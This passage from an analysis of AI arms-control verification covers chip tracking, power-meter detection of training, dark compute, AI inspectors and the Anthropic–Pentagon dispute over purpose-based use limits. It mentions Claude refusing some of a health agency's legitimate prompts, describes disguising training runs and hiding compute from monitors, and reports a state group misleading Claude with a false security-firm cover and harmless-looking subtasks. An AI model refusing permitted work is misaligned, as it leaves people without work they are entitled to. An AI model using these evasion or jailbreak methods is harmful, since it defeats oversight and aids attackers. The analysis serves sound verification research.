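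New chips are the easiest to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already in circulation are harder to find. They report that Epoch AI, using public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located only 15 percent of them in specific buildings. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but outsiders can't tell how much.

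An inventory tells B the most that A's chips could do. It doesn't show whether the chips are even switched on.

### Telling training from inference

When thousands of chips train a model together, they work through a batch of data and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with it. Inference has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and need different amounts of work.

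Training, inference and other work are easy to tell apart on a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished the three kinds of work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

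B is unlikely to get a probe onto every chip in A's data centres, but A might accept a meter on the cable that feeds the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. From five minutes of readings, their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a compliant data centre would still set off the alarm about three times a day. By combining a whole day's readings, they reduced false alarms to roughly one run in a thousand and still caught 87 percent of the runs that used the best disguise they could find. In small-scale tests, that disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model.

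These results come from simulated power data because companies keep real measurements secret. The meter detects training only indirectly, through a rhythm in power use, and some ordinary work has a similar rhythm, including inference on large batches of stored requests. An honest state could therefore face accusations that it could disprove only by showing what the machines were doing.

The chips' own sensors are another source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already collect much of the relevant usage data for billing and fraud detection. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) classifies workloads from readings that chips already produce, without slowing the chips down. But Kimpson and colleagues report that one such classifier fell from 98 percent accuracy to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when they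 were disguised. A also controls the chips that produce the readings, which is a good reason to prefer a meter outside the machines.

B might do better to prevent large training runs than to look for them. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, but a chatbot's answers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a chatbot, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

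The meter and the slow links would not stop a fleet of AI researchers of the kind Hendrycks describes, because most of the fleet's work would be inference. B might notice the training runs needed for the fleet's larger experiments, but the research could already be well advanced by then.

### Signed records and spot checks

A could also keep a record of everything its chips do, with each chip signing its entries with a secret key to make them hard to alter. Some of the necessary features already exist. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets it process data that the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current ones. The two rivals would also have to trust chips designed by one of them or by a company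 on its territory.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose avoiding that problem by leaving the chips alone and putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data that passes, the device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. B receives only the hashes. B can later pick some of them and require A to produce the original data inside a secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hashes. Optical splitters, which send a copy of a light signal down a second fibre, let A confirm that only hashes go to B.

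Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard for A to get results out of the building without leaving a trace, though it wouldn't stop A from running something secret. They deliberately leave open which work an agreement should permit.

Matching codes prove that A hasn't changed its records since it made them, but the records could have been false from the start. B can test this by repeating a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If A declares that it trained a certain model on certain data, then repeating one stage of the training should produce nearly the same result. The same model can give slightly different outputs when it runs twice on the same input, so B has to allow for small differences, which leaves A some room to cheat.

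B wouldn't have to repeat much of the work:

*chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Here *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number that B checks at random. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find at least one with 96 percent probability, however many records there are. Random checking works well for detecting a large training run, which would leave many false entries, but badly for detecting rare events. If A hid 3,000 forbidden requests among a billion ordinary ones, B would need about a million checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

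The biggest obstacle is the shared computers. Each side would have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with them, and A would have to let its most valuable code run on them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very difficult, and that most of the methods they survey need years of development.

### Computing that nobody can account for

Once B knows how many chips A has and has checked the records of what they did, it can work out how much of A's computing capacity is unaccounted for. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who contributed to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls this "dark compute". He thinks states could try to reduce it to an acceptable level, since a chip can perform only a limited number of operations a second. B can calculate the amount of dark compute by applying the formula for training compute to the unaccounted chips alone.

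Suppose A has 100,000 chips and B can account for 95 percent of their work over 90 days, leaving the equivalent of 5,000 chips unaccounted for. If each does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed, these chips could do about 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. B could therefore miss a training run 16 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

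| Largest hidden run that B will accept | Chips that can go unaccounted for over 90 days | Share of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 percent |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 percent |

The allowance covers all of A's chips, wherever they are. If A had a million, B could lose track of only 0.03 percent under the lowest cap. The allowance also shrinks with time, because a developer can save a training run and continue it later. Over a year, about 80 chips would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

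Power meters alone can't achieve this precision. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, calculated how much hidden computing could take place while the power reading still matched the declared work. Hidden work is hard to detect this way because some operations use about 25 times as much energy as others on the Nvidia A100 they tested. In the worst case, a meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity for the declared type of operation. The figure can exceed 100 percent because other types run faster. It is an upper bound that may not be achievable, but a schedule they constructed hid at least 41 percent.

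With all the extra restrictions they considered, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. For A's 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to 5,900 chips, which is about 18 times too many for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but would be good enough for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Other work may improve the figure. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current flowing into a chip fits the work its owner has declared, but so far only on one H200 in a laboratory.

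Koopmanschap and Barten offer a cruder solution, in which inspectors who can't establish what some chips are doing can have them switched off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they are used for. A might accept a shutdown of a few spare racks, but probably not of the machines that defend its networks.

### The same model and a different request

Suppose A's armed forces ask the model to plan fuel deliveries by road to forty airfields. An hour later, another office gives the same model a map of B's fuel depots and asks in what order to bomb them. Both jobs are inference of about the same length, using the same weights and chips, and only the requests and answers differ. The power meter would show nothing unusual, and if B re-ran both jobs, it would find that A's records were accurate.

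Brundage judges it unlikely that externally visible signals, on their own, will show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Later research gives no reason to disagree. Gargiulo and Kulp sort work into training, inference and everything else, Kimpson and colleagues look only for training, and neither group tries to separate military work from civilian. Brundage has some hope for combinations of software and special hardware, such as a device that could confirm that an AI system's properties had stayed the same over time, but such a device would not help in the fuel example, where the system does stay the same.

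Even an inspector who read the requests might not be able to tell what the model was being used for. The deliveries to the airfields could be for an exercise or for the first week of a war, and the officer who typed the request might not know which.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

The requests are still the best evidence of purpose, but A would never let B read them. A company that rents out a model may be able to see its customers' requests, but B doesn't supply A's model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine the secret material and report only its conclusion.

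Baker and colleagues describe how the hardware for this might work. Both governments would approve a program in advance and run it on computers that neither could tamper with unnoticed. B could keep its test questions secret, so that A couldn't prepare for them, and A could confirm that the program released nothing except "pass" or "fail". One verdict a day would reveal at most 365 bits a year, whereas the weights of a large model take up trillions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used existing Confidential Computing features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that the basic arrangement can work with a willing company, but inspecting a rival's defence ministry would be much harder.

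Mistakes by the inspector would be a serious problem at this scale. If A's model answered a billion requests a day and the inspector wrongly flagged one in a million, there would be a thousand false alarms every day. If the inspector reported only a single pass or fail for each day, the result would always be "fail". The governments could allow a certain number of flags, but A could hide real violations within that allowance.

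They would also have to write down what the inspector should look for. General staffs routinely plan for war with their rivals, and B presumably tolerates this because its own staff does the same, so a rule against planning an attack on B would prohibit normal staff work. A rule against designing more powerful AI models would be easier to write and apply, since code for training a model looks different from a list of targets. An AI inspector might therefore be more useful for enforcing a ban on automated AI research than for detecting a bid for dominance.

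### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley considers a fairly modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, and neither would have to stop developing AI. He gives three reasons from the history of arms control why even this could fail.

The data centres that hold evidence of A's compliance also hold A's secrets. To check the size of a training run, B might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how much data flows between them. The answers would also help B work out how quickly A could mobilize its computing in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings serve the intelligence agencies.

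Daley next warns that better monitoring can also mean better spying. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in routine compliance data can use the same data to reconstruct a laboratory's experiment schedule. It could combine the data with satellite images, job advertisements and chip shipment records. A would have to consider both what B could learn now and what B might learn in ten years by running a better model on the stored data.

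Finally, technology can't determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two governments had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In talks about AI, an opponent of the agreement could always argue that 320 unaccounted-for chips were too many.

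Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A fears espionage and withholds data. B becomes less certain, and sceptics in its government demand stricter proof. That proof requires more access, which makes A more afraid. Better technology can speed up this cycle and leave less room for agreement.

That is a convincing account of how talks could break down, but it doesn't always hold. Better satellites helped the SALT negotiators do without inspections, and Daley accepts that remote sensing can make verification less intrusive. But satellites can't show what A's chips are doing.

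Daley's main remedy is filterability, which requires that evidence of compliance be separable from all other information, both in the technology and in the institutions that handle it. The inspected state must also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore other information isn't enough. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that anyone could do this for large AI systems against a hostile state.

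Cankaya and colleagues' proposed device meets part of the requirement, since B holds only hashes and A can watch each one leave. Filterability is far easier to achieve for a limit on computing than for a limit on purpose, because B needs little more than one reliable number to enforce a compute cap, while judging purpose requires someone or something to examine the secret requests themselves.

Daley adds that if a system discovers a forbidden training run only after A has finished and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges. The 90 days in the example above might be too long.

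### Marking military AI

Governments could also try to make military AI look different, so that nobody would have to infer its purpose from secret requests. Vaynman and Volpe propose this in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI itself in the dead zone, so they reject an IAEA for AI and worry more about what AI will do to other weapons. For instance, an uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, so it could look like an ordinary cargo vessel.

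Their solution is an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would agree to keep AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian products. Its members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military AI system, build the systems around special chips, or develop them on networks with no connection to civilian ones. They might also require military systems, but not civilian models, to make decisions in a way that auditors can follow. Regular audits would check that these features were working. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards before they could buy advanced military AI from members, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

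Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join, since armed forces are rich customers and a firm that stayed out could lose their business. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. The leading states would also benefit, because visible weapons deter rivals without deception and governments can negotiate limits on weapons they can recognize.

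The watermark is the weakest part of the plan because, although it can identify a military system, a system without one could still be military. Vaynman and Volpe cite missile silos as a case in which policy choices created a visible difference. A state could hide that difference only by leaving its missiles exposed, whereas it loses nothing by leaving out a watermark unless an auditor catches it.

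Separate networks are more promising because armed forces have their own reason to want them, which is that isolation protects military secrets from hackers. A state that moved its war planning onto a civilian network to disguise it would risk exposing those secrets.

The cartel also depends on demanding conditions, which Vaynman and Volpe set out in a footnote. Cheating must bring only a limited and short-lived advantage, and the first state to build artificial general intelligence must not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its rivals. These conditions may well hold if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. But the states that most need reassurance are those that fear a rival's decisive lead through AI, and they believe the conditions don't hold. Vaynman and Volpe also expect breakthroughs to stay fairly public because companies make most of them. But the models that mattered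 most in METR's work at Anthropic were unreleased, which suggests that breakthroughs may not stay public.

### Approved programs and military data centres

Another option is to let chips run only approved programs. This would do little to limit what a general-purpose model is used for, because approving the model means approving everything people can ask it to do. It would work better for a program with a single job, such as forecasting the weather, because approval would nearly determine how the program is used.

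Restrictions on data could be more precise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes tamper-resistant devices that would sit beside AI chips and enforce agreed rules. They could prevent ordinary chips from training on certain dangerous biological data, limiting that training to controlled facilities. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that a device might detect that its chip was operating a military drone and shut it down. Baker and colleagues think governments could limit specialized military models by restricting training on weapons data, though they warn that small models, which their methods don't cover, are often good enough for narrow military jobs. Neither data restriction would limit a general model that learned about strategy from ordinary books and received secret maps along with the request.

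A simpler approach is for A to declare certain data centres as military and keep inspectors out of them, while opening the rest to checks. A chip's location would then show who was using it. Declaring the military sites would expose them to attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and B can probably find A's large data centres anyway.

The exemption would need a size limit. A closed military data centre with 5,000 chips would leave the same gap as the 5 percent in the example, enough for a hidden training run of 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP every 90 days. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, A could exempt only about 320 chips, which is probably far too few for the armed forces of a great power.

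A better compromise would be to monitor the military site for training and ignore everything else. B could have a power meter on the supply cable, and inspectors could check that the links between groups of chips were too slow for a large training run. Neither measure would require anyone to read requests to the model or enter the room where A's officers work. A could keep its planning, image analysis and network defence secret, and B would have some assurance that A wasn't training a more powerful model there. B would still have to tolerate whatever A did with its existing model, including automated AI research.

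## What model suppliers can tell about use

Foreign inspectors would struggle to learn what State A uses its model for, but the company that supplied the model is better placed to find out. It knows its customers, can refuse to serve them, and can often examine their requests if the model runs on its own servers. AI companies already apply purpose-based rules to general-purpose models, such as letting customers look for software flaws to repair them but not to break into systems. If a supplier can't reliably apply such a rule to its own customers, a rival state has little hope of applying one to another country's armed forces.

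### Finding a flaw to repair it

To find flaws that need repair, a security researcher, or an AI model doing the same job, reads a program's code and looks for places where it mishandles what users send. Many of these are harmless because other code stops harmful input from reaching them, so the researcher often writes a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw, to show that it is real. After changing the code, the maintainers run the proof of concept again to check the repair. An attacker follows the same steps up to the repair. Turning a proof of concept into a reliable weapon may take more work of the same kind.

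A security scare in October 2026 showed how closely AI's uses in attack and defense are connected. It involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, which together let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. *PHP2Shell: PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that each flaw scored 9.2 on a ten-point severity scale. The security company Wiz, which helped disclose the flaws, said frontier models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack. AI also helped defenders test the repairs, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026).

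News of the flaws leaked early, and PHP's maintainers rushed out emergency patches on 21 October. Many organisations, including the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, took their websites offline as a precaution. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the defenders' lead was short. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

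A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. For any one server:

*time exposed = date its owner installs the patch − date attackers have a working exploit*

AI brings both dates forward, but not equally. Attackers need to write an exploit only once, while every server owner has to install the patch. Some owners will also install the wrong one. Cross notes that updating WordPress, which runs on PHP, did not fix the flaws in PHP itself.

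If the model that patches State A's networks finds a flaw in software that State B also uses, A has a way into B's servers until B repairs them. After the model has finished its work, A chooses whether to report the flaw or keep it secret.

### Vetting the customer

A request to find a software flaw looks the same whoever makes it, so suppliers also consider who is asking. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets approved users do security work with its models that might otherwise be blocked. Individuals can verify their identity to get access, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. OpenAI still uses automated monitoring to detect misuse.

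Anthropic was more restrictive with its Mythos model. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity instead of putting it on general sale. The company briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos outside the company and later gave government partners access, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

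Identity checks deter criminals who don't want to give their names, but they are less useful against an intelligence service, which can set up a real company with real employees. Asking about the project helps, since a company that says it wants to find flaws in its own software is easy to believe. But outsiders found the PHP flaws, and a rule that let people audit only their own code would have stopped them from looking.

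Monitoring can show what a customer does next. Someone who asks for a patch and then tests it is probably repairing something, while someone who asks how to avoid a particular company's security team may be planning a break-in. But professional testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks, do both. The supplier also can't see what happens to an exploit once a customer copies it to another computer.

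Suppliers find it hard to judge purpose from requests, and have mistakenly allowed harmful uses and blocked legitimate ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and had split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a workaround. Neither case involved the 2026 programmes.

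Even a good check lets some attackers through. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. A check that rejects 95 percent of attackers and 2 percent of honest applicants would admit 5 attackers and turn away 198 honest applicants. That result may be acceptable for crime, because the supplier can watch the 5 and cut them off. The result is less reassuring if one of the 5 works for a hostile government and needs access only once.

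Some customers have more than one purpose. The court order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos. The NSA protects American government networks and also spies on foreign ones. Anthropic could know that the NSA was its customer without knowing which of these jobs the agency was using the model for.

### Testing encryption by attacking it

Cryptographers test a code by trying to break it, much as biodefence researchers need the germ to test a vaccine. People can trust the code a little more if the attempt fails, but a method that succeeds both shows that the code is unsafe and can be used to attack those who rely on it.

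In late 2026, AI companies came close enough to breaking encryption to alarm the American government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break codes itself.

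The New York Times had already reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

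Goldwasser has a point about how long a secret can last, but a delay of even a few months could matter if governments and companies used it to replace vulnerable encryption. The NSA's request makes sense on that view, but it would look much worse from Beijing, because an agency whose work includes reading Chinese communications had asked to supervise research that could help it do so. China would have no way to tell whether the small team was protecting American encryption or preparing to break China's.

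The companies had been talking with the government since the summer, and the talks stayed secret for months. VandeHei also reported that the NSA had privately rejected or pulled back some frontier models. A supplier may tell its own government a lot about what its models can do, but little of this reaches a rival unless someone leaks it.

At the start of December, the NSA publicly urged organisations to adopt new encryption faster. Chinese organisations can follow the same advice, and any that do will be harder for the NSA to spy on. The warning is therefore some evidence that the agency's concern was partly defensive. It doesn't show what the agency will do with the unpublished findings while other countries are still using the old encryption.

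### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already a large customer of Anthropic when the two disagreed over purpose-based rules. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms for Claude Gov were looser than the commercial ones and, by January 2026, allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

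In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before deploying Claude on a new military platform. The court order, which draws on the two sides' emails and sworn statements, sets out their positions:

| | The Pentagon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | All lawful uses, by the department and its contractors | Most uses, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
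| **Main reason** | A supplier should not have a veto over military decisions | Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and surveillance law had not caught up with AI |
| **Exceptions** | None needed, since the law sets the limits | Possible, but only with Anthropic's permission |
| **If talks failed** | Blacklist Anthropic, or force it to supply Claude without restrictions | Help the Pentagon move to another supplier |

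The Pentagon objected especially to asking Anthropic for permission. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over those operations.

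On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

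OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. By OpenAI's account, the contract allowed all lawful purposes but reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, tied largely to existing law and policy. The models would run in the cloud with safety systems that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed these arrangements as "safety theater". Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

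OpenAI's arrangement could let a supplier see more of how its models are used than a contractual ban does, if its staff and systems have access to what the military is doing. But the supplier has less ground to object to a use that is lawful.

### Two laws with different tests

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had labelled it a risk under two laws. The courts reached opposite results, largely because the laws define a risk differently.

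| Law | Who or what is a risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, a military procurement law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | A federal court in San Francisco struck down the label on 27 August |
| The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | By the majority's reading, anyone who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, 2–1, on 25 September |

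In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found no reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, noting that the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

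Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority as accepting that Anthropic had noble intentions but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court therefore didn't need to find that the company was hostile. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and that openly enforcing a contract is neither.

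The majority thus replaced a test of purpose with one of conduct and capability, which made the case much easier for the government to prove. The new test also caught a company that the judges accepted was acting in good faith. Rivals would face the same tradeoff, because a rule that ignores intentions is easier to apply but treats an honest State A no better than a dishonest one.

Both disputes could last for years. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But the label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argues that the appeals court's ruling gives the Defense Secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive, according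 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

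### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic had tried to limit what the Pentagon did with Claude but had almost no way to check compliance. On the commercial version, automated safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov had a weaker safeguard, which gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means to enforce.

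Anthropic also couldn't change or switch off a model once it was running on the military's systems. The Pentagon had justified the blacklisting partly by warning that the company might use hidden "backdoors" to disable Claude during a war, but it later backed away from that claim. Anthropic only delivers the model, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

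The appeals court accepted that there was no remote switch but still saw a risk. Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves through training, and the armed forces can't keep using an old one forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The Pentagon can test a new version, but a test may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, so a customer can't be sure what the supplier has trained the model to do. The supplier also can't see how the customer uses it.

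Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it had to rely on others to learn how the military used Claude. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about the model's role in a sensitive operation. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was the software company Palantir, and the operation was the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation. Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company.

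Anthropic and its customer were both American, and Anthropic had a contract with the customer and a security clearance for top secret work. State B would have none of these advantages in dealing with State A. If asking what a model had done could help get a trusted supplier blacklisted, State A is unlikely to respond better to the same question from State B.

The Pentagon also had difficulty sorting uses of Claude. It could have looked for the contracts in which Anthropic's restrictions might matter and left the others alone. Despite its legal authority over its contractors, the government excluded the model outright, at least in part because judging each use was too much trouble. The appeals court thought that Hegseth could reasonably avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use by each major contractor.

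### The argument over lawful use

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can choose the head of an AI company. A company that dislikes the terms can also decline the work. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

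In practice, officers in a battle can't wait for a company to respond, and they need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Parloff, who followed a hearing in San Francisco for the legal website Lawfare, reported that the government feared guardrails it didn't know about could endanger troops. The appeals court worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

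Anthropic answered that it understood its models' failures better than the Pentagon did. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control lethal autonomous weapons, but didn't claim that all autonomous weapons were wrong. On surveillance, it argued that AI could affect Americans' privacy in ways lawmakers had never considered. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported this point in their own brief, which described how much sensitive data the government already holds and how AI could search it, and argued that existing law gave people inadequate protection. A use of AI can be lawful simply because Congress hasn't addressed it yet.

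The Pentagon's argument about emergency phone calls is persuasive, and a democracy has good reasons not to let companies run its wars. But those reasons don't make a model more reliable, or explain why the government had to blacklist a supplier that had offered to help it switch to another. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that it can't check whether officials keep their promise, so the promise gives the public limited protection. It still has some value because an official who breaks it may face a whistleblower or a lawsuit, but those safeguards depend on American institutions.

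"Lawful use" is a purpose-based criterion, and the user is the first to decide whether a purpose qualifies. Like the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars, it favors the side that interprets it. American courts and Congress can correct a bad interpretation, but a foreign government can't ask them to.

Anthropic's stricter terms would have done little to reassure China either. The surveillance ban protected Americans, and the contract expressly allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare could matter to a rival, but China would have known even less than Anthropic about whether the Pentagon was complying. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about how a government may use AI against its own citizens and how far it may trust a machine with weapons, and neither was trying to write terms that an adversary could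 accept.

### What a rival could see from outside

State B can track what happens to the software flaws that State A's AI finds, even though it can't read the contract or the prompts. Software makers publish patches, often with a description of the flaw and the name of whoever reported it. State B can see how many serious flaws State A's companies and agencies report, how quickly they report them, and whether the flaws are in software that B also uses. It can also check that a patch works by installing it.

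These reports are better evidence of a defensive purpose than a declaration because reporting a flaw means giving up a way to attack. A secret flaw in PHP would have been a way into a large share of the world's websites, but once it was reported, it no longer worked against anyone who installed the patch. A can declare that a model is only for defence while keeping secret every flaw the model finds.

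Reports aren't proof, because A can report some flaws and keep others. The American government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for intelligence or other purposes. The NSA kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying, until the tools that exploited it leaked. Criminals and foreign governments then used the flaw too, most famously in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which could give its intelligence services an early look at them.

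B could make its count more informative by running its own models on the same software:

*share reported = flaws B found that A has also reported ÷ all the flaws B found*

Suppose B finds 200 serious flaws in widely used programs, and A's companies report 150 of them within three months. A may have missed the other 50 or kept them, so it is withholding at most a quarter of the flaws B knows about. If the reported share later fell to a third while A's models kept improving, B would have reason to ask why. But B would have to keep its own discoveries unreported during the test, which might leave its computers vulnerable.

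The method also gives no information about flaws that only A's better model can find. These worry B most, since B can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. A could report every flaw that B is likely to find, lose little by doing so, and withhold the rest.

Timing can mislead too. A might repair its own networks before telling others about a flaw. B couldn't tell from the delay alone whether A was using the time to attack or to help the software maker prepare a patch. Responsible researchers normally wait for a patch, since publishing too early would expose everyone.

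A company's reports may also reveal little about its government. Researchers using commercial models reported the PHP flaws, but their openness doesn't show what an intelligence agency does with the same models. A steady record of reports from State A's own agencies would reassure State B more, but only about A's patching. A couldn't publish anything about its image analysis or war planning that would reassure B without revealing the secrets it most wants to keep.

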